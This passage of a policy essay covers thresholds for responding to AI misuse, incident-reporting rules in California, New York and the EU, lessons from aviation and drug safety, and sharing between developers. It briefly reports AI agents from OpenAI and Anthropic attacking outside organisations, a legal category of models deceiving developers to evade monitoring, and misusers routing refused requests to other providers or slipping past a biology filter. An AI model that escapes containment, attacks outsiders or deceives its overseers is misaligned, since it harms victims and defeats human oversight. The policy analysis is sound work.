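A trigger of four causes a false alarm about every two years, which is acceptable if the response is an extra evaluation. A trigger of six may be better if the response is to cut off thousands of legitimate users. For the most severe harms, a single verified attempt should be enough to start a review.

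Counts also change when detection changes. A developer that has just improved its filter should first recalculate the number of cases it expects, or the extra detections will cause a false alarm. A broken filter would keep the count misleadingly low, so the developer also needs a trigger for missing data. The examples below are illustrative.

| Observation | Response | Deadline | What ends the response |
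|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful test request passes through any route without an alarm | Close the route or restore the filter, then search old records | 1 day | A week of successful tests and a completed search |
| Five or more serious attempts in a quarter, when two were expected | Retrain the classifier and add an evaluation | 30 days | Two quarters at the expected level, with detection no worse |
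| One verified case that fits no threat model | Write a scenario and check whether any safeguard covers it | 30 days | A decision, with reasons, on each slower response |
| Testers get a complete harmful answer within one day's work | Limit the capability to verified users | 7 days | Two independent teams fail to repeat the result after a fix |
| A filter blocks more than 1% of harmless questions in its field | Narrow the filter | 60 days | The error rate falls without more harmful requests getting through |

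The last trigger matters because safeguards that can only be tightened will eventually block a lot of useful work, and people will look for ways around them. But a quiet period isn't enough to justify loosening them. The developer should also show that the filter was running on every route, that testers still can't get past it, and that any fall in attempts wasn't just the result of people moving to another company's model.

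Each trigger also needs an owner who does not report to the team releasing the model. Executives who want to override a trigger should have to give the board written reasons before the deadline, because otherwise the easiest way to override it would be to do nothing.

Developers will still need to revise thresholds as they learn more, and preventing revisions would be worse than allowing them. They can make revisions easier to trust by announcing them before testing the next model and by judging current models against both the old and new wording. Under this approach, Anthropic would have stated in August whether its models could "significantly help" an expert team develop a new weapon and, if so, what protections would have followed.

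## Sharing evidence with governments and other developers

Misuse can set off a trigger only if the trigger's owner can see it. When Claude refused requests from the platform behind the chikungunya application, the platform sent them to other companies' models, and one espionage group split its work between Claude, Gemini and Codex. Suppose three providers each investigate after six suspicious requests. An attacker who sends four to each provider makes twelve in total, twice the threshold, but no provider investigates.

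Governments see even less of this evidence. A legislator deciding whether to require identity checks for people who want advanced biology help from AI models needs to know how often people misuse that help, and this information is mostly in the providers' logs. A few laws now require providers to hand some of it over.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only very large models need. These developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines four kinds:

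- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

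Only the last kind can occur without harm, and it concerns a model's behaviour, not a person's misuse of it. For most misuse, the question is therefore whether a catastrophic risk has materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight".

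The condition about oversight leaves a large gap, because even a billion-dollar attack might not count if a human criminal was clearly in charge. In the attacks that Anthropic described in September 2026, people still chose the victims.

Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour duty applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A provider that finds a user's plan to poison a crowd the next day has every reason to call the police, but the law does not require it to, because the harm has not happened yet.

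The reports are exempt from California's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the first annual report may contain very few cases or none. An empty report would mean that developers had reported no catastrophe, but it would provide almost no information about the amount of misuse.

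### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Even an incident with one victim can count as serious, because the Act's definition covers any incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

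*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical details, including a reporting deadline for each type of harm. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
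| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The provider then updates its report every four weeks, sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keeps the records for at least five years. Submitting a report does not count as admitting wrongdoing.

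The Code also applies before anything goes wrong. Signatories must monitor their models after release, for example by analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, watching public forums and known malware, and collecting information about users who break the rules. They must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Samwald and colleagues explain that a company has to start keeping track before an incident, because the evidence leading up to it is often scattered or overwritten by the time the company notices.

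Observed misuse can force a company that has signed the Code to revise its risk assessment. The company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined", and must reassess its whole framework if it has similar doubts about the framework. The Code's examples of such grounds include both near misses and serious incidents in each case. Even without such evidence, the company must normally update its reports on its most capable models every six months and review its framework every year.

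These examples include near misses that involve "a similar model", which may belong to another company. If attackers find a way round Gemini's safeguards that would probably also work on Claude, Anthropic may have to revise its own risk assessment. But it can do so only if it hears about the case, and the Code does not require Google to tell Anthropic. The Code also sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, which reach the AI Office only through updated reports or as background to a serious incident.

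#### Disputes about what counts

The Act's definition does not mention cyberattacks, so a break-in counts only if it leads to one of the four outcomes, whereas the Code lists serious breaches separately. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. *AI Act incident notification* describes the Act as inconsistent because its preamble discusses "reasonably foreseeable" effects while its definition of a serious incident requires actual harm.

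Specialists have reached different conclusions about when the EU AI Act requires an incident report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report OpenAI submitted.

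The Commission has started to use its powers. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their models' attacks on outside organisations before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, including on how they monitor the use of their models. The attacks were failures of containment, not misuse by people, but companies may still learn from the requests how much detail about monitoring the office expects.

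### New York's law, in force from January 2027

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended, final version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a critical safety incident as California's law does but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of concluding that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe one has, even if it is still investigating.

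A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports. The office has already opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The public will first see results in an anonymised annual report due in 2028.

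The version that legislators passed in 2025 covered much more. According to an earlier National Law Review article, its list of safety incidents included malicious use of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model. The amendment replaced this list with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that the new office can make rules for additional reporting, so it may be able to recover some of the lost information.

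### One ransomware case under each law

Suppose that in March 2027 a ransomware crew uses a provider's AI agents to break into twelve firms in France and New York. A member of the crew picks the firms and sets the ransoms. The victims lose $40 million in total, and nobody is hurt. On 1 April the provider discovers the crew and bans it. The logs show that the crew also asked for help shutting down a water plant and that the model refused.

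The table applies each regime to this case and to two worse versions of it.

| Event | California | New York | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused request about the water plant | No report | No report | No separate report, though it may require a new risk assessment |
| The twelve break-ins | No report, because the loss is far below $1 billion | No report, for the same reason | Report by 6 April, if the breaches are serious |
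| Worse version: the crew encrypts a hospital's files and one patient dies | No report, because one death is too few | No report, for the same reason | Report the breach within 5 days and the death within 10 |
| Worse version: agents act without human oversight and cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 5 days, or 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted |

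Other developers could use much of the original case, such as the crew's methods, the safeguards it got past and the request that failed. But only the EU would hear about the case, and even the EU might not if all twelve firms were American.

California and New York would not have required Anthropic to report the five biology projects it described in September, because it found no evidence of harm. Everything the public knows about them comes from Anthropic, which published voluntarily.

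### The push for wider reporting in California

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes SB 53 as setting a high bar and reports that advocates of stronger regulation want a lower one. In September 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had attacked outside organisations, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

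The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. It proposes wider incident reporting, mandatory standards and independent testing, according to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. After each shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would give California a formal way to change its rules in response to an incident. The proposals are not binding until the legislature acts.

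The proposals may leave out most precursors to misuse. Newsom's order was about AI systems that escape control, and the announcement does not specify whether wider reporting would include people's failed attempts to misuse a model, such as a terrorist group trying five accounts before giving up.

#### Cost

While California was still debating SB 53, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association complained that its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates create a new layer of operational burdens", as quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, as the dispute over the EU's definition shows, but the current US laws should impose little burden because they require so few reports.

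Wider reporting would take more work, much of it duplicated. A developer might have to report the same attack to New York within three days, Brussels within five and California within fifteen. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Regulators could reduce the work by accepting a single form. California and New York already allow their offices to accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard, if one ever exists.

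#### Confidentiality

Reports can contain trade secrets, details about users or a working method of getting past a safeguard. The state laws therefore keep the reports out of public records, but this also keeps them from other developers, who could use them to fix their own models. The anonymised annual reports only partly solve this problem, because they will arrive too late to stop an attacker, and because there are so few frontier developers that a report detailed enough to be useful might reveal which company it describes.

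#### Over-reporting

If the law punishes companies for failing to report misuse but not for sending useless reports, they will report everything. Suppose five providers each ban 10,000 accounts a year for cyber misuse and must report every one. A regulator with ten analysts, who each assess five cases a day, would get through about 11,000 of the 50,000 reports a year, so it would probably miss the most important one.

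This is a good argument against detailed reports on every ban, but a much weaker one against reporting precursors. A regulator could require full reports within days for severe cases and for attempts that nearly succeeded, and a quarterly table of counts for everything else.

### Learning from aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

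The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, set up a system for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which knew about aviation and had no power to punish anyone, took over the job.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works this way. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what happened. NASA's analysts read it, phone the reporter if something is unclear, and remove the names before adding it to a public database. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and the industry. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets a few other conditions, but accidents and crimes aren't protected.

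NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns users not to treat the numbers as a measure of how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. The reports are useful mainly for showing how things go wrong.

AI companies could use a similar system for their own mistakes. While Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractors' platforms, a contractor who noticed the model answering more freely than usual could have reported it to a neutral body without accusing an employer or risking a job. Other developers could then have checked their own contractors' platforms for the same fault.

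### Learning from drug safety

A drug trial with a few thousand patients is too small to reveal a side effect that harms one person in 50,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after they approve a drug. They greatly expanded this practice after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. In the United States, manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The World Health Organization has pooled reports from different countries since 1968.

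The threshold for reporting a suspected drug reaction is deliberately low. A valid report needs only a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction, and nobody has to prove that the drug caused the reaction. Even so, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

Analysts can find warning signs in such incomplete data by comparing reports with each other. If *a* of the *n* reports about one drug mention liver damage, and *c* of the *m* reports about all other drugs do, the proportional reporting ratio is:

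PRR = (a ÷ n) ÷ (c ÷ m)

Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs. The shares are 4% and 1%, so the ratio is 4. That ratio is a reason to run a study with data on how many people took the drug, but it doesn't prove that the drug damages the liver.

A government could do the same with reports from AI providers. If 30% of the cases that involve a certain attack framework target hospitals, compared with 10% of other cyber cases, the ratio is 3, which would justify warning hospitals. As with trends over time, the unknown share of cases that providers detect cancels out, as long as the framework does not change how easy hospital attacks are to detect compared with other attacks.

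### Where deliberate misuse breaks the comparison

Pilots report their own mistakes to avoid repeating them, but attackers won't report themselves, so the provider has to report them. Each report is therefore an accusation that may be wrong, and a scientist named in a secret report would have no chance to explain. For this reason, protection from punishment should cover providers and their staff for honest mistakes they report promptly, but not the people who misuse the models.

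Publishing details of AI misuse can also help attackers. Unlike physical hazards, attackers adapt to published warnings, and one who reads how a provider caught someone will avoid the same mistake. Developers and governments need these details quickly, but a summary after the problem is fixed is enough for the public.

Attackers' adaptation also makes the statistics less reliable. A drug's chemistry stays the same, so reports from several years can be combined. But if attackers drop a framework because defenders have learned to recognise it, its reporting ratio will fall even though they are attacking as many hospitals as before. Attackers could also file false reports to draw attention elsewhere, so a system for AI misuse would have to check who is reporting, even if it then removes the name.

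### Sharing between developers

Developers can warn each other much faster directly than through an annual report. Their main shared channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, flaws in safeguards, and worrying capabilities of their models. They do this in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell how often they share anything or what changes as a result. Membership is also limited, so if someone misusing Claude switches to a Chinese model, the group can no longer follow the case.

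In urgent cases, a company can directly contact the people affected. When Anthropic disrupted the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in 2025, it notified victims and coordinated with the authorities. Direct notice would also suit a case like the one in which a criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, because a report to a committee would arrive after the attacks were over.

A notice should contain technical traces that the recipient can search for, such as network addresses or distinctive prompts. Because one company's mistake could get a person banned by every company that receives the notice, it should also state how confident the sender is and include an expiry date, since an address that an attacker uses today may belong to an innocent customer next month.

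#### Antitrust law

AI developers are rivals, so competition law forbids them to make agreements that restrain trade. Exchanging an attacker's network address is unlikely to break this law. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. In 2015, Congress passed a law exempting such sharing from antitrust rules, but the law has an expiry date and was written for cyber threats, not biology or propaganda.

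The antitrust risk grows when companies go beyond sharing facts and agree on what to do. If three providers jointly decided to cut off a reseller, the reseller could accuse them of a boycott. If they agreed to withhold a biology feature, customers could complain that they had stopped competing. Each company should therefore decide on its own how to respond to the evidence, and keep prices, release dates and product plans out of the exchange. Published guidance on threats other than cyberattacks would help, because lawyers who are unsure what is legal tend to advise their clients to share nothing.

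#### Secrecy

Privacy law limits what a provider may reveal about its users, and business customers may have contracts that forbid disclosure. Providers can often avoid the problem by describing the method of misuse without identifying the user. For example, Anthropic could have told other developers, without naming the laboratory, how the smallpox-related grant application got past its filter.

Governments also keep relevant information secret. An intelligence agency may know that an institute belongs to a weapons programme, while the AI provider sees only a virologist who seems legitimate. If the agency can't share its reasons for suspicion, it could still answer a narrow question, such as whether a particular case deserves a closer look. The EU's Code encourages agreements to share information about risks, with protection for sensitive material, but does not set one up.

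### What a useful report contains

Reports under the Code already cover the dates of an incident, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and an analysis of the cause. California's form covers only the date, a brief description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Either report would help a regulator understand one incident. To revise a forecast, an analyst also needs to know how the provider found the case and how much activity it was watching at the time.

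The fields below would cover both purposes. The example continues the invented ransomware case.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared case number | The same number in every company's report on this crew | Prevents double counting |
| Actor and purpose, with confidence | Criminal crew seeking ransoms, high confidence | Shows which threat model the case belongs to |
| Steps attempted and last step reached | Technique codes, with the catalogue's version; files encrypted at twelve firms | Updates the chance of success at each step |
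| What the AI did | Agents chose most actions; a person chose the targets | Updates attempts per actor and uplift |
| Confirmed harm | $40 million, from victims' statements | Updates harm per success |
| Safeguards | Refused the water plant request; missed the searches inside networks | Shows what to fix |
| Detection method and delay | Tip from a victim, 19 days after the first break-in | Helps to estimate the detection share |
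| Exposure | 900 million conversations in the quarter, 95% of them monitored | Turns counts into rates |
| Other services involved | A second provider's model wrote the ransom notes | Shows who else should look |
| Response | Accounts banned, classifier retrained, new evaluation planned | Lets others copy or question the fix |
| Who may see it | Developers now, the public after the fix | Protects users and detection methods |

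Suppose one provider reports 30 extortion cases in a quarter from 300 million monitored conversations, and another reports ten from 20 million. Detected extortion is five times as common on the second service, at 0.5 cases per million conversations compared with 0.1, even though the first provider reported three times as many cases.

The detection method could change the conclusion again. If the second provider had just introduced a filter that found eight of its ten cases, only two were found by methods that the first provider also uses. If only those two are counted, the two providers' rates are equal, at 0.1 per million. An analyst with only the totals would have blamed the first provider, and one who also had the exposure would have blamed the second.

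Providers should fill in the exposure and detection fields even when they have found no misuse, because analysts need those fields to calculate an upper limit on undetected misuse.
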